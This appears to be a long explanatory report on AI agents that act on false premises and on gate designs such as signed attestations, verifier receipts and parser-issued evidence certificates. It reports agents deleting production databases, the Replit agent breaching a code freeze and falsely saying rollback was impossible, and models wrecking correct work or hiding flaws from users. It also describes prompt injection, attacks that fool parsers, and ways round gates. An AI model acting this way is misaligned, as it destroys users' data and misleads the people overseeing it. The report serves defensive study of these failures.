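Three incidents support the opening step, though not equally well. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) summarises the clearest, which happened at DataTalks.Club in February 2026. A coding agent was helping to move the organisation's infrastructure with Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud resources and keeps a file recording what it manages. The agent ran Terraform's "destroy" command with an out-of-date copy of that file, which deleted the production database and its automatic snapshots. Moving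 infrastructure often involves removing the old version, so permitting the command was not absurd, but the command was safe only if the file was current.

The Railway deletion of April 2026 affected PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. Its founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that a single API call wiped the database and its volume-level backups in nine seconds.

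The best-known case looks more like a disregarded instruction than a mistaken belief. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded the software community SaaStr, reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted his production database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), he had told it not to change any code without permission. Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*, quotes the agent's apology for a "catastrophic failure on my part", but we can't tell from the apology what the agent believed beforehand.

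A better example came next, when the agent told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. He seems to have believed it, as The Stack noted, although Replit's own guide described a rollback that also reversed database changes. The rollback worked, but the agent had passed its false premise to Lemkin, who could have given up on data that was still recoverable.

It is hard to estimate how common such cases are. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) catalogues 199 incidents. The largest group, 82, began with an instruction from an untrusted source. It classes another 25, including DataTalks.Club, as involving the wrong target (environment, path, recipient or amount). Only 72 of the 199 caused harm in the wild, while 89 were attacks that researchers had demonstrated on real products, so the proportions partly reflect what researchers choose to study.

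### Would narrower scopes be enough?

One objection is that these agents simply had too much access. This is true of PocketOS, whose agent held a token for the whole account, and TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* also traces the failure to production-level access during a routine task. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which collects 487 records, treats agent failures as failures of whole systems, in which a model's behaviour combines with credentials, tools and untrusted content. Fixing any one of these might prevent a particular accident.

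But sometimes, as with the servers still in use, nobody can set the right scope for a permission without first checking the premise. Zhao and colleagues took 87 customer service tasks from a standard retail benchmark and added a second customer with the same name and postcode as the person asking for help. The benchmark's lookup tool returned only the first match. When that was the other customer, 13 models changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations. Two of the newest models did so in about one in five.

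Limiting the agent to the caller's own account works only if the system correctly identifies that account, which is the premise the agents got wrong. If the same lookup had set the limit, the agent would have been limited to the wrong customer's account.

### Error or motive

The scratch tables and the DataTalks.Club database illustrate the second step. In both cases, agents deleted production data with commands their access allowed. The developer wanted the tables gone, but DataTalks.Club needed its database, so the harm depended on what the target actually was.

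But some agents do damage even when they have the right information. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 365 tasks in which the agent's work was already correct, but a message or file then falsely blamed it for a later problem. The agent could not get the facts needed to check the claim, so it should have kept the work and asked for evidence. Instead, the models damaged correct work in 12.5% to 60.1% of runs.

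In one task, a manager blamed a security certificate setting for a fault. GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged that there was no replacement certificate and that encrypted connections would fail without the setting, but deleted the setting anyway. Stronger models often gave in like this despite having the relevant facts. Claude Opus 5 damaged work in about 20% of runs, and in more than half of those it had already cited the evidence supporting the work. In the incident catalogue, agents also went beyond their goal in 27 cases, slightly more than the 25 in which they had a wrong target.

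This objection limits the argument but doesn't defeat it. The accusation in the certificate task was false regardless of why the model acted, and a gate can require evidence of a fault without determining why the agent is trying to delete something. Mao and colleagues tested such a gate on two models in four harnesses. It blocked destructive calls until the agent cited new evidence or the user confirmed a second time, and the share of runs with damage fell from 41.9% to 11.9%. However, every accusation in the benchmark was false, so the result doesn't show how often the gate would obstruct a justified repair.

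A premise check will not catch harm an agent does when all its beliefs are true. If an agent sends customer records to an outsider, knowing what they are and who will receive them, only a limit on where data may go, or someone watching, will stop it.

### Why the agent shouldn't do its own checking

Several studies suggest that agents accept claims too readily, although an agent could in principle check everything itself before acting, which would take less work than building a separate checker.

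In *Assertion-Conditioned Compliance*, Waqas, Golthi and colleagues (2025) inserted a plausible but wrong sentence about which tool to use into 197 test conversations and counted how often each of 11 models then called that tool. On average, the models complied 36.3% of the time when the user sounded confident and 27.7% when the user hedged. A misleading note in a tool's output had about the same effect as a hedging user, at 27.8%. Models that complied often recovered and finished the task correctly, so a company that tracks only completed tasks would miss those cases. Waqas and colleagues classify this as a grounding failure, in which the agent still tries to help but doesn't check the claim against its tools or records.

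Wu and colleagues found the problem in five models more capable than the fairly small ones in that study. They tested the models on six benchmarks, adding a confident but misguided suggestion from the user to each task. In the worst case, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on a set of command-line tasks fell from 67.4% to 36.0%. Claude Opus 4.8 lost less, between 6% and 16% of its original score, depending on the benchmark. On the customer service tasks, the models usually identified the flaw or the rule that stood in the way in their private reasoning, but the three Gemini models left it out of their replies to the user in 23% to 34% of those cases. A general warning about misguided suggestions helped, but losses remained large on some benchmarks.

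Zhao and colleagues found a sharper improvement in the newest models. They asked agents to act on a record, such as a flight reservation, when two records fitted the description. When the search displayed one record and mentioned that there were two, 23 of 36 earlier agents went ahead in more than half of their runs. Only six did so when the search displayed both. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra always opened the second record and never acted without asking. But when the search returned one record with no hint of another, these three models could not detect the second record and went ahead in at least 93% of runs. A stronger model can make good use of a warning sign, but only if the tool provides one. The tests covered only which record the user meant and whether a record was empty, so they don't show how the newest models handle premises about ownership or authority.

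A separate checker can block actions based on an error that the agent fully believes. *Where Reliability Lives* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers told artificial actors in a simulated world about a batch of goods that had never existed. Actors set to trust the source believed it and attempted between 837 and 961 actions per run based on that belief. The simulation's own record of the world accepted none of them. Real companies seldom have such a complete and accurate record, so this result is easier to obtain in a simulation.

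The main difficulty with the third step is that the missing fact may not be known to anyone. Sometimes, though, the fact exists and nobody has asked for it. In the retail tests, Zhao and colleagues replaced the lookup with one that returned no account until the user supplied a street address matching the one already in the company's records. This ruled out changes to the wrong account, provided the user was truthful and knew the address. The agents completed 66.5% of tasks, compared with 66.0% when only one customer had the user's name.

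### Relying on undo

A cheaper alternative to checking premises is for a company to let agents make mistakes and make sure it can reverse them. Backups work whether the cause was a false premise, a bad motive or a clumsy employee, and nobody has to decide in advance which facts matter. In all three incidents, the owners got their data back.

They were also lucky. PocketOS kept its backups on the same volume as its database, so the agent deleted both, and Railway restored the data from its own copies. DataTalks.Club lost its automatic snapshots and waited a day for Amazon's support staff to recover one that Amazon held internally. Lemkin had a working rollback and nearly didn't use it. A backup protects a company only if it survives the mistake and somebody knows it exists. Both premises also need checking, preferably before anything goes wrong.

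An engineer can correct an order, but can't take back another customer's details once the caller has read them. When the retail lookup returned the wrong customer first, the agents revealed some of that person's data in more than 90% of conversations.

Being able to undo an action also does little good if nobody learns that it should be undone. Zhao and colleagues gave 13 of the earlier agents a tool for restoring what they had changed and told them that the action was reversible. Agents that had been cautious before acted more often. Twelve of the 13 acted in cases where the search had shown a second matching record, and 11 of those 12 told the user about the second record in at most half of the runs in which they acted.

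## Signed statements from outside sources that a precondition holds

In the retail tests, the company's records already contained the street address that would have told two customers apart, and the agents did better once the lookup required it. A company can generalise this by listing, for each risky type of action, the facts that must hold first and an outside source that must vouch for each one. A premise listed in advance like this is called a precondition. A signed statement from an identified source that the precondition holds is an attestation, and the source is the attester.

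In the preprint *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, Salfeld-Nebgen (2026) bases a design for AI agents on this rule, which he takes from the way institutions already handle doctors, judges and finance officers. A prescription for a controlled drug requires a verified patient record, a check for interactions with other drugs and a valid registration with the US Drug Enforcement Administration. A different authority vouches for each, and nobody examines how the doctor reached the decision. Uchibeke's gate could not work like this, because his rules are not allowed to query outside systems.

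### The agent as courier

In Salfeld-Nebgen's design, the company draws up a list of governed actions. The agent can plan these actions but has no power to carry them out. A separate program called the hub has that power and serves as the gate, while the agent carries messages between the hub and the attesters:

1. The agent declares the action it wants to take. The hub returns a random identifier for this request and a list of the attestations it requires.
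2. The agent takes the identifier to each attester. The attester checks one condition and signs the result together with the identifier, its own name and an expiry time.
3. The agent submits the attestations to the hub, which checks them and applies a fixed policy. The hub refuses anything that the policy does not expressly allow.
4. If the policy allows the action, the hub either carries it out or gives the agent a narrow token for it. It also records the decision in a log whose entries depend on the earlier ones, so a later change to an old entry would show.

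The agent can't write an attestation itself because it doesn't have the attesters' private keys. Even if the agent is wrong about whether a build passed its tests, or an attacker has persuaded it that testing is unnecessary, the build system will sign only what it has on record.

When the agent makes a request, it checks the published description of the governed action to learn what evidence it needs. The company can therefore add a precondition without changing the agent.

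### A deployment with three attesters

Salfeld-Nebgen's main example is an agent that has finished a new feature and wants to deploy it to production, the version of a program that real users depend on. The policy needs facts from three attesters, namely the system that builds and tests the code (known as continuous integration, or CI), the code review system and a security scanner. The CI system returns this attestation:

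| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| `source_id` | `ci_pipeline` |
| `intent_id` | `int-7f3a` |
| `expires_at` | 12:05:00 UTC on June 23, 2026 |
| `payload` | `tests_passed`: true; `coverage`: 94.2 |
| `signature` | computed over the four fields above |

Coverage is the percentage of the code that the tests run. The hub first checks the signature on each attestation against a public key that the attester registered in advance. It then confirms that the identifier matches the request, that the attestation has not expired and that no required attestation is missing. Only after these checks does it combine the payloads and test them against the policy, which permits the deployment when all of these hold:

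- `tests_passed` is true
- `coverage` is at least 80
- `approvals` is at least 2
- `unresolved_comments` is 0
- `critical_vulns` is 0
- `high_vulns` is 0

The last two count critical and high-severity vulnerabilities. Suppose two reviewers have approved the code and left no open comments, the scanner has found nothing serious, and the agent submits everything at 12:03. The hub deploys the feature. Small changes to the story lead to a refusal:

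| What happens instead | Why the hub refuses |
|---|---|
| The agent submits at 12:06 | The CI attestation expired at 12:05, so the agent must get a new one |
| The agent submits a security scan from yesterday's deployment | The scan carries the identifier of yesterday's request |
| Someone changes the identifier on that scan to `int-7f3a` | The signature no longer matches the data |
| The agent submits no security scan | A required attestation is missing |
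| Only one reviewer has approved | All the attestations are valid, but the policy requires two approvals |

The expiry time limits the gap between check and use but does not close it, because researchers could publish a new vulnerability at 12:04. The hub also fails closed, so it will refuse even an urgent security fix if the scanner is down.

No field in the example's CI attestation or policy names the version of the code, a weakness that Salfeld-Nebgen does not discuss. The agent could ask the CI system about Monday's version, deploy Tuesday's, and still pass every check. A random identifier ties evidence to a particular version only if the hub records which version the agent declared and the attesters consult that record. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu and Zhang, 2026), a related specification, makes this link explicit. It requires the agent to first specify one exact action in full,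 and any authority the agent receives covers only that action.

An agent that delivers attestations can also choose which ones to deliver. Suppose one test fails about half the time for no clear reason. The agent could ask the CI system for an attestation, discard it if the test failed, and ask again until it gets a pass. The hub would receive only the pass. Borthwick and Msebenzi avoid this in a draft extension to Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, which covers conditions such as whether a market is open or a wallet holds enough money. The program that checks the purchase fetches the attestation itself, and a failure ends the agent's authority to buy.

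Their draft, which is also an individual proposal and not a standard, covers a simpler kind of replay too. An attestation that a wallet holds $100 could justify two $100 payments if both arrive before the attestation expires. For payments, the checking program must therefore remember which attestations it has accepted.

For the cost-cutting agent, the hub could enforce the rule that a server must have been idle for 45 days by requiring a signed statement from the company's network monitoring system. The system would not sign, because the server had not been idle that long. A statement covering only the past two weeks would be true, but it would confirm the same figures that misled the agent.

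Salfeld-Nebgen has published a proof-of-concept program but no measured evaluation, so his work does not show how long an agent needs to collect three attestations, how many bad deployments the hub would stop, or how often it would block a good one. He expects the overhead to be worthwhile for high-stakes actions but possibly too high for routine ones.

### Receipts for claims that need judgement

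A build system can look up a test result it has on file, but other premises require someone to weigh evidence, such as a purchasing agent's belief that a supplier holds a safety certificate. "The verification.* Constraint Family" (Krausz, 2026) proposes a signed receipt for claims of this second kind. A service called a verifier checks the claim before the agent acts, and the receipt records the verifier's finding and whether the agent should act or halt.

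The proposal is an individual Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the IETF. No IETF group has adopted it. This revision is dated October 1, 2026, and expires in April 2027.

The verifier must report one of four states:

- **verified**: the evidence supports the claim
- **contradicted**: the evidence is inconsistent with the claim
- **indeterminate**: the verifier checked, but the check settled nothing
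- **not evaluated**: the verifier made no check

The verifier must also give a reason for an indeterminate result. "Divergence" means that sources disagreed, such as when one register lists the supplier's certificate and another lists it as withdrawn. "Absence" means that the check produced no signal. A buyer might phone the certifying body in the first case and ask the supplier for a copy in the second.

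The verifier's own equipment can also fail, for instance when a database times out. Krausz requires a separate marking, `instrument_failure`, so that nobody mistakes a broken check for a finding about the supplier. In a real case he describes, one observer queried a web service so often that it received 3,008 "too many requests" responses in nineteen days, while another observer, who queried the same address once a day, received none. The first observer's frequent queries caused the refusals, so it would have been wrong to report that the service had been unavailable 3,008 times.

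The verifier turns a state into a decision using a published set of rules that Krausz calls a mapping. His reference mapping allows the agent to act only if the claim is verified, the verifier's confidence reaches a threshold and the claim has survived adversarial testing, a deliberate attempt to undermine it. In every other case the decision is to halt, even if the verifier supported the claim with high confidence but never tested it adversarially.

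A third party can recompute this decision because the receipt contains both the inputs and the result. An auditor would:

1. check the signature on the receipt;
2. fetch the mapping and confirm that its digest matches the one in the receipt;
3. apply the mapping to the recorded state, confidence and adversarial result;
4. confirm that this gives the same recommendation and the same "act" or "halt";
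5. check that the receipt has not expired.

Any mismatch requires a halt. The auditor doesn't have to trust that the verifier's software applied the rules correctly. Publishers may not change a mapping's rules after releasing it, so an auditor can check a receipt years later under the rules in force when the verifier issued it.

This procedure catches a verifier that reported "act" when its own findings required "halt". It doesn't test the findings, because the verifier supplies the state and the confidence score. Anyone who wants to dispute the findings needs to see the evidence. A web address is a poor record of that evidence because the page may change or disappear.

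Krausz therefore lets the verifier pin its evidence. For each source, the receipt records the address, the time of retrieval and a digest of the content exactly as it arrived. An auditor with a copy of the page can compute its digest and confirm that the verifier judged the same page. The receipt doesn't include the page itself, so this check is possible only if someone kept a copy.

A verifier that uses pinning must pin every source whose content it received, but the receipt would not reveal whether it had left out an inconvenient one. Anyone relying on the receipt must also trust the verifier about the retrieval time, and the digest can't show whether the source has since changed.

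The draft's reference mapping doesn't yet cover the marking for failed instruments. The mapping dates from May 2026, before Krausz introduced the marking, and he doesn't allow changes to a published mapping. An auditor who recomputed a receipt with that marking would get a different recommendation from the verifier's and would have to reject the receipt as malformed. The action would stop, as it should, but the auditor would attribute the problem to the receipt instead of the broken equipment. Krausz lists the missing rule among his open issues.

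The quality of the findings is a bigger concern. Krausz reports that in May 2026 an earlier software version of a working implementation scored 57.6% on AVeriTeC, a set of real-world claims to check against web evidence. At that level, a receipt could fairly often pass every step of the audit and still carry the wrong state. Krausz does require verifiers to publish how they calibrate their confidence scores, so that others can spot a verifier that inflates them.

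### Proving what code ran

In computer security, "attestation" can also mean a signature over measurements that a computer stores in its hardware. Salfeld-Nebgen's attesters instead issue statements that something has been shown to meet specified requirements. *RFC 9943*, a June 2026 IETF standards document by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, gives both definitions and recommends saying which one applies.

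In hardware attestation under IETF's *RFC 9334*, a computer produces evidence about its own state, which could include digests of the software it loaded. A verifier compares the evidence with a policy, and another party, such as a bank, uses the result to decide whether to deal with that computer.

For the cost-cutting agent, this could prove that the approved program was running on a machine nobody had tampered with. That would have been true on the day of the shutdown, but the proof would have given the company no reason to stop the agent, because the program worked as its developers intended and reached a false conclusion from accurate figures.

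The two methods can complement each other when a precondition depends on a calculation. Salfeld-Nebgen lets the agent run approved code, for example to calculate a drug dose, and submit proof that this exact code produced the result. The proof can come from a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that signs what it has run. It can also be a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a calculation is correct without revealing the private data used in it. The hub can then rely on the arithmetic, but if the patient's record gives the wrong weight, the code will calculate the wrong dose and the proof will still be valid.

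### Valid attestations on malicious software

The main objection to precondition attestation is that a signature shows that a source made a statement, not that the statement is true. Sporny and colleagues state the same limit for signed credentials, and Salfeld-Nebgen accepts it for his hub. One of his basic assumptions is that the attesters are honest, independent and careful with their keys.

An attack in May 2026 showed what can happen when that assumption fails. TanStack is a family of JavaScript packages that developers download from a public registry called npm. Many packages there carry build attestations, which record where and how a package was built. SLSA (2026), a project that sets security levels for software builds, describes how attackers published 84 malicious package files with valid attestations:

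1. They proposed a change to TanStack's code. A misconfigured workflow ran code from the proposal with the access rights of the project itself.
2. That code planted malicious files in a cache, a store of reusable build materials.
3. TanStack's release workflow later loaded the cache. The attackers' code then ran inside it, read a login token from the machine's memory and used the token to publish the packages.

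The attestations correctly named TanStack's repository, release workflow and build service, so a customer who checked that the package came from the expected builder would have found nothing wrong. The security company StepSecurity, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages*, said that build attestations confirm which pipeline produced a package but not whether the pipeline was behaving as intended.

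StepSecurity and others also described the attestations as "Build Level 3", a label that SLSA disputes. Level 3 requires a build service to prevent one build from poisoning another's cache, and to keep signing secrets out of reach of the code it builds. TanStack's build met neither condition, and npm's built-in attestations reach only Level 2. According to SLSA, a service that met Level 3 would have prevented this attack. Checking how well an attester protects itself before relying on what it signs can therefore guard against some false or misleading attestations.

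Salfeld-Nebgen's hub might also have helped here. Both workflow runs that published malicious packages ended in failure because TanStack's own test step had detected a problem, but the attackers had already published the packages with the stolen token. If the hub had been the only way to publish, and had required an attestation that the tests had passed, it would have rejected the packages unless the attackers also falsified the test result. That may be possible for someone whose code is running on the build machine, and Birkholz and colleagues list falsified test results among the threats to software supply chains.

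An honest attester can also sign something false. The company's inventory program would do this if somebody had forgotten to add the payment system to the inventory. Borthwick and Msebenzi warn about sources that sign outdated or misconfigured data, and they recommend a way to temporarily stop trusting such a source, which helps once somebody has noticed the fault.

### When several attesters share one mistake

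Salfeld-Nebgen spreads trust across several attesters so that no single one supplies the whole basis for a decision. In his deployment example, though, each attester vouches for different facts. Nobody else checks the security scanner's reports, so one false report can let a vulnerable program through even if the CI system is reliable.

Suppose each of the three attesters makes a false statement 1% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that at least one statement is false is then 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%. If they instead all checked the same fact and the hub required them to agree, the chance that all three were wrong would be 0.01³, or one in a million.

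That second figure holds only if the three sources are independent. If all three look up the fact in the same database, and the database is wrong 1% of the time, their joint answer is also wrong at least 1% of the time. All three signatures would still be valid, and the hub has no way to detect that they rely on the same record.

SLSA describes a way to get fairly independent checks on software. Other organisations, known as rebuilders, build the same package from the same source code on their own machines. The poisoned cache at TanStack would not have reached them. If the build was reproducible (the same source always produces identical files), comparing the builds would also have exposed the malicious version. Rebuilding offers no protection if the malicious code is already in the source.

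Few other premises can be rebuilt from scratch like this, but a company can look for sources that would fail for different reasons. In the server case, it could check the network monitoring system and ask the person responsible for payments. The two are unlikely to make the same mistake about the same server, because the monitoring system might miss a connection that happens once a year and the person might forget a server that nobody has mentioned since it was installed.

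Krausz allows a receipt to state how independent its sources are, including how many separate web domains they came from. He deliberately doesn't prescribe a method for measuring independence, because he expects a fixed formula would soon be out of date. The verifier only has to name the method it used. A count of domains alone would be easy to misread, since five news sites that reprint the same agency report would count as five.

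Public logs offer a different kind of protection. In the architecture Birkholz and colleagues describe, a source registers its signed statements in a log that can only be added to, so it can't quietly withdraw or replace an embarrassing one. They state that this holds dishonest or compromised sources accountable but does not prevent them. The first false attestation would still get through. Later ones become less likely if the source has a reputation to protect, which is one reason it matters who runs the attesters.

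### True attestations for a harmful plan

An agent can also do harm even when every attestation is true. Suppose an attacker has persuaded a coding agent to leak customer records. The agent first deploys a nightly backup of the customer database. A week later, it deploys a setting that lets administrators change where the backups go. In its third deployment, it changes the default destination to a server the attacker controls, which has a name that looks like a storage company's.

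Each change passes its tests, gets two approvals and contains no known vulnerability, so the hub deploys all three. The reviewers might catch the last one, but the hub would not, because its policy covers only the quality of each change. Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that his design can't prevent an agent from splitting a harmful goal into legitimate steps. He compares it to a doctor who follows every procedure while prescribing a drug for an illegitimate purpose.

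Salfeld-Nebgen's hub issues a signed receipt after carrying out an action, and the policy for a later action can require that receipt. In his medical example, an agent cannot prescribe for a transferred patient until the hub has a receipt for the release of the patient's earlier records. This only enforces sequences that somebody thought of in advance. For the three deployments, somebody would have had to foresee that a backup, a setting and a new address could together cause a leak. Salfeld-Nebgen suggests that people also review new or unusual patterns of actions.

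The agent might also bypass the hub. If the company governs deployments but lets the agent edit configuration files freely, the agent could change the backup address in a file without sending the hub a request. Salfeld-Nebgen leaves each company to decide which actions to govern and what evidence to require, and he considers those decisions harder than the cryptography.

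## Evidence certificates for what an agent reads on a screen

Agents that work through screenshots, web pages and documents constantly depend on facts such as whether a web page has a "Download invoice" button in its lower right corner, or whether the account number in a scanned letter ends in 41. They sometimes misread these facts or accept something an attacker planted. A build system can sign a test result because it ran the test, but nobody will sign a statement of what the page or letter shows.

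Zhang and colleagues designed a gate for this situation in May 2026. They count a proposition as a premise if its truth would change the correct decision about an action. Ordinary software reads the same screen as the model and issues a record, called a certificate, for each fact it can confirm. The certificate contains what a parser, a program that extracts structured information from raw data, found on the page. Unlike an attestation, it has no outside authority behind it. They call an agent that works behind this gate an evidence-carrying agent.

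### Checking a click and an email

Each type of action has a schema, a fixed list of the conditions it needs. Zhang and colleagues call these conditions predicates. They wrote schemas with three or four predicates each for five actions: clicking, typing, opening a web address, sending a message and extracting information. They found the predicates by applying their test for premises to common actions of browser agents, email programs and document tools.

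When the model proposes an action, the gate looks up the schema, and three parsers look for evidence:

- The first reads the page's code, which shows how the page is built and where its parts came from.
- The second recognises printed text in images.
- The third reads the accessibility tree, a description of buttons, labels and fields that browsers provide for blind people's screen readers.

A certificate records which predicate it supports, how confident the parser is and how much the source can be trusted. The gate accepts a certificate if it matches a required predicate, the confidence is high enough and the source has a trusted label. If every predicate in the schema has an accepted certificate, the gate allows the action. Otherwise it prompts the user or blocks the action. Nothing the model writes counts as evidence, because the gate needs to check the model's claims about the screen.

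Suppose a user asks an agent to download September's invoice from a supplier's website, and the model proposes to click a button. The click schema has three predicates:

| Predicate | What must be true | Evidence in this invented case |
|---|---|---|
| `ui_element` | The button exists where the model says it does | The page code and the accessibility tree both list a button there |
| `task_match` | The button fits the user's request | Its label reads "Download invoice, September" |
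| `safe_source` | The button comes from a trusted source | It belongs to the supplier's own page, and the supplier's domain is on an approved list |

The gate allows this click. If the button were inside an advertisement that imitates the supplier's design, the evidence for `ui_element` and `task_match` would look the same. But the page code would show that this part of the page came from another company, so `safe_source` would have no trusted certificate and the gate would not allow the click.

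Sending an email needs different evidence. Suppose the schema requires that the user asked for the message, that the recipient's address comes from a trusted source, and that the attachment may leave the company. To establish that the user asked, the gate accepts only a certificate labelled as coming from the user. A document containing the words "the user has approved this" can't supply one, however accurately a parser reads it. Similarly, an address that appears only in an outsider's PDF doesn't meet the trusted-source requirement. Text recognition can confirm that the address is printed on page 3, but not that it belongs to the user's lawyer.

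Certificates have types, so that evidence for one kind of fact can't stand in for another. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) proposes a similar rule for other kinds of evidence, under which the gate ignores or rejects any property that a source isn't competent to establish. For example, a program that runs software tests can't certify that a human approved the release.

### A bound on wrongly allowed actions

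The gate itself is a short piece of deterministic code, and Zhang and colleagues prove that it never allows an action with an uncertified predicate. A wrong decision therefore has to come from somewhere else. The schema may have omitted a condition that mattered, a fault in the software may have let the action bypass the gate, or a parser may have certified something false. The probability that at least one of these happens is no greater than the sum of their separate probabilities:

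P(wrongly allowed) ≤ δ_schema + δ_impl + Σ ε_p

Here δ_schema is the probability that the schema omits something relevant, δ_impl is the probability of an implementation fault, and ε_p is the probability that the parsers falsely certify predicate p. The sum covers the predicates that the model asserted without support.

With invented numbers, suppose δ_schema is 0.02, δ_impl is 0.001, and an action has three unsupported predicates, each with a false certificate rate of 0.005. The bound is then

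0.02 + 0.001 + 3 × 0.005 = 0.036,

or at most 3.6% of such actions.

The sum is a looser bound than necessary because it adds the chances of a false certificate for each of the three predicates, while the gate requires certificates for all of them. If all three predicates are false, the gate passes the action only if the parsers make all three mistakes on it, which can't happen more often than the rarest mistake. The smallest error rate therefore bounds this term, and the total falls to 0.02 + 0.001 + 0.005 = 0.026. This holds even if the mistakes aren't independent, which matters because a single trick may well cause errors in several parsers at once.

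In the tighter version, the schema accounts for 0.02 of the 0.026, so a company with these numbers would gain little from better parsers. The error rates are also hard to interpret when someone is attacking. A parser may misread one ordinary page in 200, an error rate of 0.005, but an attacker who finds a page it misreads can use that page every time.

### Attacks on the parsers

In their hardest tests, Zhang and colleagues tried to make the parsers issue false certificates. In the first round, 15% of 1,500 attempts got an unsafe action past the gate. They then made four repairs, including tracing where each part of a page came from, detecting look-alike characters and comparing the accessibility tree with the page code. After the repairs, none of 1,700 attempts succeeded. When they removed the image check for look-alike text, one type of attack succeeded every time.

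They calculate from the 1,700 failed attacks that the true bypass rate is probably below 0.22%. This bound applies only to attacks like those tested. The attacks fell into 17 types of 100 each, and within each type a given parser was fooled either every time or never, so the result is closer to 17 observations than to 1,700. Even if the 17 types were a random sample of all possible attack types, which they aren't, the failure of all 17 would be compatible with about 16% of new types succeeding.

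Even after the repairs, four of the five types of attack on the accessibility parser produced false certificates every time, and the gate stopped them only because it also used the other parsers. A 100% error rate for one parser would make the sum in the bound useless, so the gate's safety depended on combining sources. Combining them helps only if at least one source resists the attack. When Zhang and colleagues attacked two unrepaired parsers together, all 100 attempts succeeded.

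Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had less success with cross-checking in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. They compared a model's reading of a screenshot with the page code, and also used a second model to confirm the reading. An advertisement disguised as part of the site defeated the comparison with page code in one common banner format, and small changes to an image's pixels defeated the second model. Narrow checks missed other attacks, while broader ones stopped many legitimate tasks. Their checkers were AI models, whereas Zhang and colleagues use conventional parsers, so the same attacks might not work against the parsers. But both designs assume that attackers will struggle to make several readings of a page agree on something false, and Foerster and colleagues show that this can be easier than it sounds.

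Zhang and colleagues also found a serious weakness when they altered the metadata that a simpler parser reads from benchmark records. None of 493 changes to the content got an unsafe action through, but 428 of 600 changes to the structure of the metadata did. An ordinary malicious web page could not make these changes, because an attacker would need control over the systems that produce the metadata. The weakness still matters for a company whose internal records anyone can edit.

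### Constructed tasks, browser pages and replays

In the next test, Zhang and colleagues ran all three parsers on 200 tasks they had constructed. Of these, 60 were harmless, 70 contained planted instructions and 70 relied on a false belief without any planted instruction. The gate stopped all 140 unsafe actions and let the agent complete all 60 harmless tasks. When it used only one parser, it failed to stop 40% of the attacks based on false beliefs.

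They also tested the gate in a real browser, on 120 tasks modelled on a standard web benchmark. It stopped all 85 unsafe actions and allowed 30 of the 35 harmless ones. It asked the user about the other five because it couldn't verify the site the agent wanted to open. One extra question in every seven harmless tasks might be acceptable before a payment, but most people would find it tiresome for ordinary browsing.

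Real websites would probably produce more such questions, because the parsers depend on data that many sites supply badly. On 600 tasks that each needed a particular kind of evidence, switching off either text recognition or the accessibility tree cut completion of harmless tasks to 66.7%. WebAIM's *tolerating inaccessibility* reports an average of 56.1 detectable accessibility errors per home page across a million popular sites in 2026. Many of these errors would not affect a parser, but if a button has no label, the gate could have nothing to certify.

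The largest test provides the weakest evidence because Zhang and colleagues assumed that the certificates were correct. They took 7,488 records of actions that GPT-5.4 had planned on six public benchmarks and replayed them through the gate, which stopped all 4,805 unsafe actions and allowed all 2,683 harmless ones. This confirms that the code follows its rules, but not that real parsers would produce the right certificates.

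The replay is more informative about what happens without parts of the design. When the model issued its own certificates, all of the unsafe actions went through, as they did with no gate. The same happened when the gate ignored where evidence came from, or when Zhang and colleagues removed predicates from the schemas. With safety instructions in the model's prompt, 58% of the unsafe actions went through. The instructions failed more often on false beliefs (86%) than on planted instructions (51%), presumably because a false belief contains no suspicious command for the model to notice.

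The 100% for an agent with no gate reflects the design of the replay more than how often agents fall for attacks. In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues in which the attacker could retry up to five times, the ungated agent carried out 47.3% of the unsafe actions. Newer models can do much better. In *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, Shaw (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Terra followed only one of 43 planted instructions without any defence. Shaw also shows that scoring can easily mislead. A scorer that counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used the attacker's chosen tool gave a success rate of 21.7%, but the rate was 1.2% when Shaw checked what the agent had done with the tool in the same runs. His tests cover planted instructions, though, and an agent that ignores these may still misread a price.

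None of these experiments followed a live agent through a long task on real websites, where it might receive partial evidence and have to recover from a refusal. A page can also change after the parsers read it, so *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) recommends taking a fresh screenshot immediately before each click.

### Asking another model to judge

A company could avoid schemas and parsers by asking a second model whether each action is safe. Zhang and colleagues tried this with GPT-5.4, and their simplest judge allowed 99.25% of the unsafe actions in a set of 500 tasks. They then tried to improve it, using 200 tasks for each new version:

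| Judge | Unsafe actions allowed | Harmless actions allowed | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions only | 99.25% | 84.85% | 3.0 s |
| Given the list of predicates | 91.00% | about 85% | 4.0 s |
| Must quote evidence for each predicate | 85.49% | 85.71% | 4.4 s |
| Majority vote of five answers | 87.56% | 100.00% | 42.9 s |
| Must reconsider its first verdict | 79.27% | 71.43% | 15.1 s |

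The parsers and gate took less than 0.2 seconds per task. Voting didn't help much, which suggests that the judge was repeating the same mistake, not guessing. Its instructions were to distrust text from web pages and emails, but it still had to work out from the text which parts to trust.

A check on the researchers' own labels suggests why that is difficult. Claude Opus 4.7 read 150 of the model's claims, without their certificates, and judged whether trusted evidence supported each one. It agreed with the labels only 33.3% of the time and tended to accept claims that contained phrases such as "trusted instruction". The comparison was partly unfair because the labels depended on the certificates, but convincing wording clearly isn't a good guide to whether a claim has evidence behind it.

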